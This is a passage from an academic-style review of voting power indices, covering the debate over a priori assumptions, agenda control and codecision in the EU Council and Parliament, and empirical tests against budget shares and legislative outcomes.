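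Felsenthal and Machover (2003) replied to Albert in *The voting power approach* with an example of 20 voters. If every total of yes votes from 0 to 20 is equally likely, the probability that all 20 vote yes is 1/21, the same as the probability that exactly ten do. But there is only one way for all of them to vote yes, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten yes voters. Felsenthal and Machover thought it would be irrational to bet on both events at the same odds, and they would give each of the 1,048,576 combinations of votes the same probability.

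Felsenthal and Machover agreed that the principle can lead to contradictions when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose we know only that a square room has sides of up to 2 metres. If every length is equally likely, the side is shorter than 1 metre with probability 1/2. But we could just as well assume that every area up to 4 square metres is equally likely, and then the probability is 1/4. They argued that this problem does not arise with a finite list of clearly distinct, indivisible events, such as the ways 20 people can vote.

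This is a reasonable argument for starting with combinations of votes. Five yes votes in the seven-member body can come about in 21 ways, whereas a list of who voted yes fully records the vote. The shared-p story also requires an even spread over a continuous quantity, and the principle is unreliable in such cases. But a record of votes can be divided further by what produced it. Seven yes votes might result from a bill that everyone likes or from a threat that frightened the doubters. A spatial model lists the possible bills and ideal points instead of the votes.

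The bet is also less one-sided than Felsenthal and Machover suggest. Someone who accepts their odds must give a unanimous yes vote about a one in a million chance, even though the bill might be one nobody could object to. After hearing the first 19 members vote yes, this person would still offer even odds on the twentieth. The shared-p assumption makes the probability of a twentieth yes 20/21, which seems much more sensible for people voting on the same bill.

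Another defence of the principle leaves the same gap. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, derived it from two of the axioms behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. He showed that people who know the possible states, but have no information about how plausible each one is, must act as if they were all equally likely. The result applies once someone has drawn up the list of states, but Garrett and Tsebelis objected to how the index users drew it up.

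Felsenthal and Machover answered Albert's other charge by saying that the theory is mainly a tool for designing rules but can also make testable predictions. They had calculated that the Treaty of Nice's voting rule for a Council of 27 members would make a random bill far less likely to pass. They therefore predicted that the Council would tend to get bogged down unless governments lowered the threshold considerably. This prediction is testable, but it assumes that governments vote independently. The example of 28 members shows how much smaller the effect of enlargement could be if governments tend to like the same bills.

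Christian List, a philosopher and political scientist, accepted in *The voting power approach* (2003) that the theory of power indices has no falsifiable implications. He defended it as a theory of measurement that can supplement explanatory and normative theories of politics. This is a good answer to the claim that political scientists should ignore the indices, but it doesn't settle which measure they should use.

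### Leech and the right to choose

In *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, the economist Dennis Leech (2003) thought Albert had confused the study of voting power with the use of indices. Some of the most useful results in the study of voting power require no probabilities. One is that Luxembourg was powerless in the Council of 1958. Leech found others in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where most countries belong to groups that share a seat on the Executive Board, and the director each group chooses casts all its votes as a bloc.

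Spain, Mexico and Venezuela shared a seat with five Central American countries. Leech assumed that the group made its decisions by a simple majority of its weighted votes, so a decision needed 46,495 votes. Any two of the three large members had more than this, but none of the three could reach it with only the five small members, which had 9,301 votes in total. The small members were therefore never pivotal, and the three large ones had equal power even though Spain had 30,739 votes and Mexico 26,108.

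Estonia's position in the Nordic and Baltic group was harder to see. It had 902 of the group's 76,276 votes, and a majority was 38,139. There are two cases in which it comes close to mattering:

- Sweden and Finland together have 37,093 votes. Estonia would bring them to only 37,995, while any other member would take them past the threshold.
- Denmark and Norway can reach at most 36,855 with two of Iceland, Latvia and Lithuania, and Estonia's votes are not enough to close the gap. With all three they have 38,281 and do not need Estonia.

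Estonia therefore had no voting power, although Iceland, with only 524 more votes, had some.

For cases where power is a matter of degree, Leech justified counting all combinations equally without relying on the principle of insufficient reason. He said that each voter has a right to vote either way, and that counting every outcome once respects that right.

This explains why an analyst should include every combination of votes, but we can't infer how often people will vote yes or no from their right to do either. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, replied that counting all voters equally is different from counting all combinations of votes equally. A model can treat voters exactly alike and still allow for their votes tending to move together, as the shared-p model does.

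Leech also quoted the founders of the subject to show that they never took the coin-toss assumption as a description of behaviour. James Coleman wrote in 1971 that researchers could test both parts of the assumption, that yes and no votes are equally likely and that votes are independent.

### A test on election results

Gelman and colleagues carried out such a test on elections, using the fact that independent voting makes large elections very close. If n people vote by tossing coins, the gap between the winning side's share and one half shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In a state with a million voters, each side's share would be between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent about 95 per cent of the time.

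They compared this prediction with the results of American presidential elections in each state from 1960 to 2000. For each result they calculated how far the vote share was from one half, and then found the exponent α for which this formula fitted best:

distance from one half = c × (number of voters)^α

α would be −0.5 if people voted independently and 0 if size were unrelated to closeness. The best fit was −0.16. With 100 times as many voters, the coin-toss model predicts a distance one tenth as large, but the fitted curve gives one about half as large.

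Gelman and colleagues repeated the comparison for both chambers of the state legislatures, the House of Representatives from 1896 to 1992, the Senate, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. They left out contests in which the loser received less than 10 per cent of the vote. In every set the best exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5, and overall the results were roughly consistent with −0.1.

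They blamed the failure on swings in opinion. A recession or scandal changes many voters' minds at once, so the parts of a large state do not vote independently. To check this, they took the presidential vote in each of the 435 congressional districts and removed national swings by shifting each year's results so that the national average was one half. They then shuffled the districts at random into artificial states, which removed state and regional swings. The best-fitting exponent was now −0.494, almost exactly what independent voting implies.

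The test matters most when deciding how many votes to give countries of different sizes. Penrose thought a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million, because the square root of 100 is 10. His reasoning depends on large elections being much closer than small ones. Gelman and colleagues found it roughly fair to make votes proportional to population, which would give the larger nation 100 times as many. A power of 0.9 fit their data slightly better and would give it about 63 times as many, but they hesitated to recommend such an awkward rule.

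They did not object to ignoring current preferences when designing a constitution. They noted that nobody wants to give Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes because their politics are far from the national average. But they thought that a rule meant for general use should rest on assumptions that are right on average, and that its proposers have to show that the assumptions meet that standard.

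The findings are much less informative about the power of governments within the Council. A citizen's influence there depends on the chance of deciding an election at home and the chance that the resulting government decides the vote in the Council. Gelman and colleagues applied their results to the Council but tested only the first chance, because their European data came from elections and included no votes by ministers. For the second, they assumed that a member's power was roughly proportional to its votes, which they had checked for the Electoral College under the coin-toss model. The index values for the fifteen governments could therefore be reasonable even if the square-root rule is wrong.

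The explanation is more relevant to the Council than the exponents are. Ministers all vote on the same text, and the Commission has a reason to write one that will pass, so the ministers' votes would be more alike than coin tosses. But countries that pay into the budget and countries that receive money from it may regularly vote in opposite ways, which neither ignorance assumption allows for.

Other evidence is mixed. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) used records from the German Pirate Party's online platform, where members could delegate their votes to one another. Indices that treat all outcomes alike fitted the data poorly and underestimated the potential power of people who held many delegated votes. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, an experiment in supervised online chat rooms, found that two standard indices did reflect the power that blocks of votes gave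 their holders. But the experimenters had designed the chat rooms to remove most political forces other than vote trading. The elections that Gelman and colleagues studied had many such forces, so their results are compatible with the experiment's.

### Results that survive a change of assumption

Some findings do not depend on how an analyst represents ignorance. If no combination of votes makes a member pivotal, as with Luxembourg in 1958 and Estonia in its IMF group, that member has no voting power under any assumption about behaviour. Gelman and colleagues give an example in which four districts have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, a majority wins, and the district with 2 votes can never affect the result.

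A member's veto also does not depend on the assumption about how votes are distributed. If nothing can pass without that member's consent, Coleman's power to prevent action is 1 for the member, provided that proposals sometimes pass. The member's chance of being pivotal does depend on the assumption. Under unanimity, each of seven members is pivotal in 1.6 per cent of cases if votes are independent and in 14.3 per cent if they share p. For members without a veto, the power to prevent action depends on the assumption too. When five of seven votes are needed, it is 15/29, or 52 per cent, for independent votes and 5/21, or 24 per cent, for a shared p.

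Under any assumption that treats the members alike, members with equal votes have equal power, and a member with more votes never has less power than one with fewer. These results no longer hold once an analyst includes information about particular members. In the critics' example, all seven governments had one vote, but those in the middle of the line had more power than those at the ends.

The size of a member's power is much less secure. Suppose three of the seven members always vote against another three. Each member may still vote yes half the time, but the seventh always faces three yes votes and three no votes. It is never pivotal if a proposal needs five votes, and always pivotal if a proposal needs four.

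Ratios between members can change just as much. Consider a company in which one shareholder has 20 votes, 40 others have one each, and 31 votes are needed:

| | Independent votes | Shared p |
|---|---|---|
| Large shareholder is pivotal | 99.9% | 48.8% |
| A given small shareholder is pivotal | 0.08% | 1.3% |
| Ratio | about 1,300 to 1 | about 38 to 1 |

If each small shareholder votes by tossing a coin, their votes nearly cancel out and the large shareholder almost always decides. If they all have the same unknown probability of voting yes, they often lean so strongly one way that the large shareholder cannot outvote them.

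Observation can help to choose between the two figures. Felsenthal and Machover cite a study in which Leech compared the indices with expert judgments of who really had power in large companies. For companies with a few large shareholders and many small ones, the Banzhaf index matched the experts' view of the large shareholders much better than the Shapley–Shubik index did. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) points to the same pattern of large and small votes in the IMF's Board of Governors and uses only the Banzhaf index. Leech's result is a good reason to prefer that index for such bodies, but it relies on evidence about how shareholders behave, which the a priori approach was supposed to do without.

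Felsenthal and Machover told Albert that their theory does not specify what is fair. It can help drafters equalize power or distribute it unequally in whatever way they prefer. Drafters can give members of equal standing equal power simply by giving them equal votes. They need an index if they want one member to have exactly three times another's power, and the weights they choose will depend on whether they expect members to vote independently.

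## Whether control of proposals outweighs votes

The critics' second objection was that an index for the Council leaves out whoever writes the proposals. Felsenthal and Machover replied that the theory can represent several institutions at once. A composite voting game joins smaller voting bodies into a larger one. For example, a law might pass only if the Council and the Parliament each approve it under their own rules.

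### Several institutions in one voting game

The consultation procedure makes a simple composite game with eight players: the Commission and the seven governments in the Council. A law passes if the Commission and at least five governments support it. It also passes if all seven governments support it, because a unanimous Council can replace the Commission's text with its own.

| Player | Pivotal cases, of 128 | Penrose–Banzhaf measure | Shapley–Shubik index |
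|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | 28 | 0.219 | 0.250 |
| Each government | 16 | 0.125 | 0.107 |

Adding the Commission nearly halves each government's Penrose–Banzhaf measure, which was 0.234 for the Council alone. Felsenthal and Machover warn that larger games that include the Parliament need a third voting option, because an abstention in the Parliament is neither a yes nor a no. In the Council, an abstention counts as a no under qualified majority and as a yes under unanimity.

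But a composite game only shows whose consent a law needs. The numbers above would be the same if a government wrote every bill and the Commission could only approve or reject it. In Garrett and Tsebelis's spatial model, the Commission can move policy from 1 to just short of 5. If government 3 wrote the bill instead, it would propose 3, and governments 4 to 7 and the Commission would accept.

Napel and Widgrén measured how much this matters in a Council of 27 members. They compared the rules of the Treaty of Nice, which required 255 of 345 votes, with the easier rules of the Treaty of Lisbon, which require 55 per cent of the states with 65 per cent of the population. They drew ideal points and the status quo at random and counted how often a small change in each player's ideal point would change the outcome. The table shows the Commission's share of all such cases, next to its Shapley–Shubik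 index in the composite game:

| Rules | Composite game | Commission's views unrelated to governments' | Commission agrees with the middle government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 24% | 36% | 36% |
| Lisbon | 32% | 48% | 65% |

The composite game understates the Commission's power because it often counts a government as deciding the outcome when the Commission has got its favourite policy.

For the Council as a whole, the traditional measure moves in the wrong direction. Every government's Penrose–Banzhaf measure rises under the Lisbon rules, and the sum of the 27 values rises from 0.42 to 1.71. In the strategic model, the probability that any government determines the outcome stays just below 30 per cent if the Commission's views are unrelated to the governments', and falls from 35 to 25 per cent if the Commission agrees with the middle government. The easier rules mainly help the Commission,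 because it needs fewer governments to pass its text, while the Council still needs all of them to amend it.

The indices are much more accurate for comparing governments with one another. With an unrelated Commission, the Shapley–Shubik index was within 1 per cent of every government's relative strategic power under the Lisbon rules and within 8 per cent under the Nice rules. The exception is a Commission in the middle under the Lisbon rules, where Malta's index is 0.75 per cent but its strategic share is only 0.28 per cent. Small states are usually pivotal near the middle of the line, where such a Commission can often pass its own favourite policy whatever they prefer.

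### The order of votes

Nurmi (2011), in *Aspects of Power Overlooked by Power Indices*, argued that controlling the agenda matters far more than small changes in voting weights. Parliaments usually choose among several versions of a law by taking a series of votes between two options at a time. His example has three parties and three policies, which one can call the motion, the amended motion and the third option:

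| Party | Seats | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | Third option | Motion | Amended motion |
| B | 28 | Motion | Amended motion | Third option |
| C | 49 | Amended motion | Third option | Motion |

Parliament first chooses between the motion and the amended motion, and then between the winner and the third option. If the parties vote for the policy they prefer in each vote, A and B choose the motion by 51 to 49. A and C then replace it with the third option by 72 to 28, so B ends up with its last choice.

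If B loses four seats, two to A and two to C, then A, B and C have 25, 24 and 51 seats, and C can pass the amended motion alone. The amended motion is B's second choice, so B does better with four fewer seats. In Nurmi's version, B loses all 28 seats, which A and C share equally, and the result is the same.

B has not become more powerful. At first any two parties had a majority, so each had a Banzhaf index of 1/3. After the change, C has an index of 1 and B has 0. B is lucky that C, which is now in control, wants something B finds acceptable. B could also have got the amended motion with its original 28 seats by voting for it in the first round, since the unamended motion was going to lose in the second.

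The example gives better support to Nurmi's argument if one keeps the original seats and changes the order of the votes:

| First vote | Winner faces | Result if parties vote for what they prefer | Result if parties look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion against amended motion | Third option | Third option | Amended motion |
| Third option against motion | Amended motion | Amended motion | Motion |
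| Third option against amended motion | Motion | Motion | Third option |

Whoever chooses the order of votes can get any of the three policies, even if the parties anticipate later votes. Changing the number of seats each party holds doesn't affect the results as long as any two parties have a majority. The Banzhaf index correctly shows that the parties have equal voting power, but it leaves out the person who sets the order.

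Richard McKelvey proved a more general result in 1979. It applies when policies have at least two dimensions and, for every policy, a majority prefers some alternative. If members always vote for whichever of the two policies before them they prefer, someone who controls the sequence of votes can lead them from any policy to any other.

Dividing a budget of 100 among three members shows how this works. Each wants as much as possible, and two votes are enough. Member C controls the agenda:

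| Proposal | A gets | B gets | C gets | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33 | 33 | 34 | |
| First | 50 | 50 | 0 | A and B |
| Second | 60 | 0 | 40 | A and C |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 99 | B and C |

C gets almost everything, even though a majority gained at every step. But if A and B know which proposals are coming, they will accept the first and reject the second. A turns down 60 because accepting it would later leave A with nothing, so C ends up with nothing.

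Nurmi recognises this limit. Members who look ahead never end up with a policy that they all like less than another available one. The agenda setter may still have considerable influence over the outcome, as in the three-party example.

A qualified-majority requirement also limits what control of proposals can achieve, since fewer changes can attract enough votes. König and Pöter (2001), in *Examining the EU Legislative Process*, mapped governments' positions on four proposals in two dimensions. Each map had a set of policies that no qualified majority would agree to leave, so no order of votes could move policy out of it.

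### Bargaining between the Council and the Parliament

Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *The Inter-Institutional Distribution of Power in EU Codecision*, made the main attempt to measure the balance of power between the Council and the Parliament while accounting for strategy. Under codecision after the Amsterdam reform, a bill on which the two institutions could not agree went to a Conciliation Committee with 25 members from each side. Napel and Widgrén modelled only this committee, although just 16 per cent of codecisions reached it in 2003–2004, because if both sides can foresee what the committee would agree on, neither has a reason to accept a worse deal earlier.

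Earlier models let one side make a final offer that the other could only accept or reject. Bernard Steunenberg and Antoaneta Dimitrova gave this right to the Council's president, while Christophe Crombez gave it to the Parliament. Napel and Widgrén thought neither side could credibly refuse to keep talking after its offer was rejected. They instead used the Nash bargaining solution, which is the policy that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the status quo.

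Suppose the status quo is 0, the Council's ideal point is 0.3 and the Parliament's is 0.5. A side's gain is how much closer the new policy is to its ideal point:

| Policy | Council's gain | Parliament's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

In this model, the Council gets its ideal point because it is closer to the status quo and so has less to lose if the talks fail. The closer side always gets its ideal point unless the two sides want to move policy in opposite directions, in which case nothing changes.

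The voting rule inside each institution determines which one is usually closer to the status quo. Napel and Widgrén first gave each government one vote and required 18 of 25. To move policy to the right, the Council then needs the eighth government from the left, while the Parliament, which decides by simple majority, needs its median member. If all ideal points are random between 0 and 1, the eighth government is at 0.31 on average and the Parliament's median member is at 0.50.

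Napel and Widgrén measured power by the sensitivity of the outcome to each side's ideal point:

| Assumptions | Parliament | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo at 0, one vote per government | 0.024 | 0.976 |
| Random status quo, one vote per government | 0.023 | 0.590 |
| Random status quo, actual Council weights | 0.037 | 0.543 |
| As above, with seven equal and united parties in the Parliament | 0.089 | 0.464 |
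| As above, with a single united party in the Parliament | 0.097 | 0.390 |

With the actual weights, a small shift in the Council's position moves the outcome by 54 per cent of that shift on average, compared with 4 per cent for the Parliament.

The Council has an advantage over the Parliament in this model, which contradicts Tsebelis and Garrett's view that the Amsterdam reform made the two equal, although the method is close to the one they recommended. The result also complicates the claim that control of proposals outweighs votes. Neither side has a special right to make proposals in the model, so the Council's advantage comes entirely from its higher majority threshold. But the Council's influence peaks at a threshold of about 65 per cent of its votes, and under unanimity the two sides can agree on a change in less than 8 per cent of cases.

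The size of the Council's advantage depends on the model's assumptions. If each side cares more about avoiding large losses than about small improvements, the agreement moves towards the middle, though it stays closer to the more reluctant side. The model also treats every bill separately, so the Parliament cannot give way on one bill in return for gains on another.

Napel and Widgrén also found that governments' shares of power under codecision were roughly proportional to their Shapley–Shubik indices, although the errors for small states were quite large. They took this as some support for using the indices inside the Council.

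### Whether the Parliament really set the agenda

Tsebelis argued that under the earlier cooperation procedure, the Parliament could set the agenda if the Commission adopted its amendments. Peter Moser replied in 1996 that the Parliament had only a conditional veto. As König and Pöter explain the disagreement, Moser, Crombez and Steunenberg assume that the Commission foresees the Parliament's amendments when it writes its proposal. On this assumption, the Parliament gains nothing from the right to amend, because the Commission will not accept a change it has already chosen not to make.

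The Parliament can still threaten to reject the Council's position. This threat matters if the Parliament wants less change than the Commission and a qualified majority of governments do, and if the governments are too divided to override a rejection unanimously. Moser thought the Parliament could at best make the Commission choose a policy that every government preferred to the status quo. Crombez allowed that amendments could matter if the Parliament had better information or if preferences changed during the procedure.

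In the 1989 dispute over car emissions, the Parliament got more change than the Council wanted by threatening a veto, so the case fits neither account neatly.

König and Pöter tested the competing models on four proposals on pregnant workers, working time, subcontracting and free movement. They divided these into 78 issues and took each government's position from the minutes of Council working groups. The Commission and the Parliament usually agreed, as Garrett and Tsebelis had assumed, and had the same position on 83 per cent of the issues.

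Each model predicted between 71 and 73 per cent of the outcomes correctly, so we cannot tell from this which is right. Most of the correct predictions came from issues where the Parliament's special powers made no difference. The Parliament could have set the agenda on 27 issues and used a veto on two. The models were right about 13 of the 27 and one of the two.

Three issues from the working time proposal show why the proposer's power is hard to predict. The status quo is 0 and both the Commission and the Parliament want 1:

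| Pivotal government's ideal point | Furthest policy it would accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The first two outcomes were as far from the status quo as the pivotal government would accept, which is what a powerful proposer would achieve. In the third case, the pivotal government got its own favourite policy, even though it and the proposers held the same positions as in the second case.

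König and Pöter combined the issues into two-dimensional maps and found that none of the four proposals met the conditions for a successful parliamentary amendment. They concluded that all the models overestimated the agenda setters' power and that the Council often tended towards consensus. This is a useful correction, but four proposals are a small sample, and a government's last recorded statement may have been a bargaining position.

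### How the Council decides in practice

Ministers often agree unanimously, or nearly so, when a qualified majority would be enough. Napel and Widgrén mention two explanations. Governments may reach a compromise informally and use the official procedure only to adopt it, or ministers who expect to lose may pretend to agree to avoid a public defeat. The minutes that König and Pöter used show working groups settling the points everyone agreed on before going through the disputed ones.

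The government that holds the Council's rotating presidency speaks for the others in talks with the Parliament and has some choice of position. Suppose the status quo is 0, the pivotal government is at 0.3 and the eighteenth of 25 governments is at 0.7. The presidency can defend any position from 0.3 to 0.6, because the pivotal government prefers all of these to no agreement. This gives the presidency influence beyond its own votes, although a position further from the status quo weakens the Council in bargaining with the Parliament.

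Under codecision, the Council needs unanimity to accept parliamentary amendments that the Commission opposes, but the Commission has only an informal supporting role in the Conciliation Committee. Under cooperation, too, the Commission could not always prevent policy change. It preferred the status quo on six issues in the working time proposal, and policy changed on three of them.

If governments rarely outvote one another, the majority threshold might seem unimportant. But Felsenthal and Machover's argument that negotiations take place with the voting rule in mind suggests a test. If the threshold did not matter, one reluctant government would be able to stop a change as easily as a group large enough to block it. König and Pöter list positions and outcomes for all 24 working time issues, and sorting them by what governments wanted gives:

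| Governments' positions | Issues | Policy changed |
|---|---|---|
| All wanted change | 7 | 7 |
| A qualified majority wanted change, but at least one government did not | 9 | 7 |
| Too few wanted change for a qualified majority | 8 | 2 |

A blocking minority of governments usually stopped a change, while smaller groups seldom did. On the two issues where a qualified majority wanted change and did not get it, the Commission or the Parliament preferred the status quo. These results come from a single directive, in which governments could trade concessions across issues. Even so, they suggest that the threshold affects the bargain. A government can lose on several points and still vote for the final text, so we can learn little from a nearly unanimous vote about who gave way.

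### When a proposer has a large advantage

A proposer has the most power when the status quo is bad for the members whose votes the proposer needs. In Napel and Widgrén's model of consultation, the Commission gets its favourite policy only if the pivotal government prefers it to the status quo and the governments cannot all agree on something else.

The proposer also needs its text to be harder to amend than to pass, which is why the Lisbon rules helped the Commission. They helped it more when it was moderate. When the Commission agreed with the middle government, its chance of getting its favourite policy rose from 20 to 46 per cent. When its views were unrelated to those of the governments and could be anywhere on the line, the chance rose from 17 to 27 per cent.

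Finally, control of proposals outweighs votes only if nobody else can make a serious counteroffer. In the codecision model, both sides could keep making offers, and the side closer to the status quo had the advantage.

Nurmi concludes that power indices are suited to comparing members who have similar options. Governments voting on the same text in the Council have broadly similar options, except the one that holds the presidency. Under the consultation procedure, the Commission's options are different because it can choose what the governments vote on.

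## Whether indices predict who gets what in the Council

If power indices work best for comparing governments that vote on the same text, one might expect governments with higher index values to get more out of the Council. Garrett and Tsebelis instead expected Britain to have less influence than its votes suggested, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg to have more.

A failed prediction would count against using the indices as forecasts, but not directly against using them to judge fairness, because a rule can treat members equally even if one of them keeps losing. Defenders of the indices still can't ignore the evidence, because Felsenthal and Machover use a priori power as a rough long-term estimate of actual power, and other researchers have used it to forecast what enlargement would cost.

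No one can measure power directly, so researchers have studied two things it ought to affect. One is the share of the Union's budget that each country receives, which is a suitable test of the Shapley–Shubik index. The other, better suited to testing the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, is how closely laws match what governments wanted.

### Voting power and budget receipts

Kauppi and Widgrén (2004), in *What determines EU decision making?*, tested the indices on members' shares of the Union's budget from 1976 to 2001. If voting power alone determined the budget, each country's share of the money would on average equal its Shapley–Shubik index. The main alternative is that money goes where it is needed, since most of the budget supports farming and poorer regions. Kauppi and Widgrén put both explanations into one equation:

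budget share = a + b × (Shapley–Shubik index) + c × (share of farm production) + d × (relative income per head).

Their estimates of b ranged from 0.545 to 0.645, and their estimates of c from 0.387 to 0.405. The index and farm production are both shares of a total, so one can read b roughly as the share of the budget that followed voting power. In a later paper, *Voting Rules and Budget Allocation in an Enlarged EU*, they put this share at about 60 per cent.

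The figure rose to as much as 90 per cent when Kauppi and Widgrén used measures that allow some governments to have similar preferences and vote together. This result helps the case for voting power, but it also supports Garrett and Tsebelis, who had said that the indices needed this kind of information.

Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz (2016), in *Key drivers of EU budget allocation*, extended the data to 2012 and tried another index, the nucleolus, which divides a prize so that the most dissatisfied coalition is as satisfied as possible. If a proposal needs the support of A and either B or C, the Shapley–Shubik index gives A two-thirds of the prize, while the nucleolus gives A all of it.

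They also replaced ordinary regression with a model designed for shares, which cannot fall below 0 or exceed 1. The table shows how many percentage points of the budget went with one extra percentage point of power or of farm production. The last two columns count the British budget rebate and similar compensation as receipts:

| Index and method | Power | Farm production | Power, with rebates | Farm production, with rebates |
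|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik, ordinary regression | 0.545 | 0.352 | 0.768 | 0.200 |
| Shapley–Shubik, model for shares | 0.426 | 0.205 | 0.563 | 0.079 |
| Nucleolus, ordinary regression | 0.221 | 0.504 | 0.324 | 0.404 |
| Nucleolus, model for shares | 0.161 | 0.237 | 0.235 | 0.114 |

Power matters in every row, but its effect ranges from less than half to seven times that of farm production. Zaporozhets and colleagues prefer the nucleolus and conclude that earlier work exaggerated the role of power. From 1973 to 1985, however, the nucleolus gave each of the four largest members a quarter of the power and the other members none, even though every member received some money every year.

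The indices also explained budget shares better than the voting weights did, which modestly supports calculating an index instead of just counting votes.

### Other explanations for the money

Large countries have more votes, but also more people and more farms. Balado-Naves, García-Valiñas and Zaporozhets (2026), in *Bargaining over EU Budgetary Items*, report a correlation of 0.90 between budget shares and the Shapley–Shubik index from 1976 to 2020. This is unsurprising if both depend on a country's size. Zaporozhets and colleagues include farm production and income per head in their equations but not population, so their estimates of the effect of power may include some of the effect of size.

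Comparing countries per person avoids this problem. A column on the economics website VoxEU divides each country's shares of power and spending by its share of the population, so that 1 is average. For the budget period from 2000 to 2006, Luxembourg scores 20.1 for power and 10.8 for spending. But Luxembourg hosts several of the Union's institutions, and *Budget Allocation in an Expanding EU* (Widgrén 2006) attributes its high receipts to administrative spending.

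Balado-Naves and colleagues cite better evidence than the case of Luxembourg. In several studies, by Rodden, Mattila, Aksoy and others, countries with more votes or more a priori power per person received larger transfers. One explanation is that large states buy the support of small ones, because a payment that is generous for Ireland or Luxembourg costs the rest of the Union little.

Widgrén doubts that need explains farm spending. He cites Richard Baldwin's finding that the largest 1.5 per cent of farms received 27 per cent of the money, while the smallest 52 per cent received 4 per cent. This is good evidence against the idea that the Union spends its farm budget on poor farmers. It doesn't show that countries' votes explain how much they receive, since a policy that pays farms for their size or output would also favour large farms, whichever country they were in.

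Some of the money also results from bargains in which voting weights hardly mattered. In the Community's early years, France pushed for generous farm spending, and Germany accepted it in exchange for a common market. Britain got its rebate because by 1984 the Community was running out of money, and the other governments needed British consent to raise the limit on members' payments. Counting the rebate raises the estimated effect of power from 0.545 to 0.768 in the first row of the table. But any member could have vetoed the higher limit, so Britain's ten votes do not explain why it got the money.

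Proposal power matters too. *Who gets what, when, and how revisited* (Aksoy, 2010) found that, between 1977 and 2003, countries gained financially if they held the Council presidency when governments decided how to allocate the budget. This supports Garrett and Tsebelis on agenda setting. But the presidency rotates, giving every member the same opportunity eventually, so an index that ignores the presidency could still be a reasonable guide to long-run averages.

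Voting-power indices also don't account for what each country wants the money for. Balado-Naves and colleagues estimate that the average member would give up 0.82 percentage points of the Union's structural funds, which support regional development, for one more point of its farm spending. The figure is 2.18 for Spain and 0.19 for Luxembourg. They see this as evidence that governments trade one kind of spending for another. But their equation holds a country's total share of the budget constant, so a country that gets more farm money must get less of something else. The negative relationship between farm and structural spending would therefore appear even if governments traded nothing.

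### A forecast of the cost of enlargement

In 2006 Widgrén gave the approach a harder test by using it to predict the cost of the 2004 enlargement, when ten countries joined the Union. He assumed that each member's budget share would match its voting power and estimated the cost at 20.1 billion euros. When he compared this estimate with the 2005 budget, it was off by more than 15 billion. He had also calculated that the new voting weights saved 2.6 billion euros compared with the old ones, so the error was nearly six times that saving.

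Widgrén still thought the model was useful. He pointed out that it makes long-term predictions, that the new members had not had time to use their influence, and that their payments were rising towards the predicted level. He also noted that the old members had set the spending plan for 2000 to 2006 before the new ones joined. If governments had failed to agree on the next plan, something like the old one would have stayed in place, at least for a while, which weakened the new members' bargaining position.

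That last explanation is plausible, but it relies on the status quo and who set it, two factors that Garrett and Tsebelis had criticised the indices for leaving out.

### Positions and outcomes on 162 issues

The best-known data on laws come from *The European Union Decides* (2006), a book by Robert Thomson and colleagues. They interviewed experts about 66 Commission proposals from 1999 to 2001, which contained 162 controversial issues. For each issue, they recorded every government's preferred policy, how much it cared about the issue, and the final outcome, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Governments might have exaggerated their positions, but Thomson concluded in *Resolving Controversy in the European Union* (2011) that hidden preferences were not a major problem in the data.

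Golub, in *How the European Union does not work*, gives the example of a dispute about honey labels. A position of 0 meant no label of origin, and 100 meant a label naming the region. France, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain wanted 100 and cared a great deal. Britain and the Netherlands wanted 0, and Denmark, Finland, Germany and Sweden wanted 20, but none of these six cared as much. The outcome was 80. One can use Golub's figures to calculate the governments' average position in several ways:

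| Weight given to each government | Average position |
|---|---|
| Equal | 55 |
| Number of votes | 59 |
| How much it cared | 73 |
| Votes multiplied by how much it cared | 76 |

Votes move the average by only three or four points, while intensity of interest moves it by about 18 and brings it much closer to the outcome.

The example is also a problem for a spatial model that treats each issue separately. The six northern governments had 35 votes, and 26 were enough to block a proposal. If the existing policy was below 80, all six would have preferred to keep it. They may have let the proposal pass because they cared little about honey, or because they gained something elsewhere in the same law.

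This is one issue, but how much governments care seems to matter on other issues too. *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (2010) compares several bargaining models on 66 legislative decisions. Golub cites this comparison and the original project as evidence that models predict outcomes better when they include this intensity.

### Which governments got what they wanted

Arregui and Thomson (2009), in *States' bargaining success in the European Union*, compared outcomes with governments' positions before and after the 2004 enlargement and found no clear winners or losers. Golub thought such studies had missed real differences because they gave every issue the same importance and compared governments' overall averages instead of comparing pairs of governments issue by issue.

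Golub calculated each government's loss by multiplying its distance from the outcome by how much it cared about the issue. On honey labels, Germany was 60 points away and rated the issue's importance at 20, for a loss of 1,200. Portugal was only 20 points away but rated it at 80, for a loss of 1,600. Golub then compared each of the four largest countries with each of the eleven smaller members, 44 pairs in all. No large country did significantly better than a smaller one. The smaller country did significantly better in seven pairs, or fourteen when he used data with estimates for missing positions.

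The second set of results makes it possible to rank all fifteen governments. A negative number means a smaller average loss than Britain's:

| Government | Votes | Average loss compared with Britain's |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 3 | −401 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | −392 |
| Sweden | 4 | −351 |
| Austria | 4 | −247 |
| Denmark | 3 | −241 |
| Ireland | 3 | −218 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 0 |
| Greece | 5 | +124 |
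| Belgium | 5 | +137 |
| Portugal | 5 | +189 |
| Netherlands | 5 | +275 |
| Spain | 8 | +306 |
| Italy | 10 | +308 |
| Germany | 10 | +328 |
| France | 10 | +603 |

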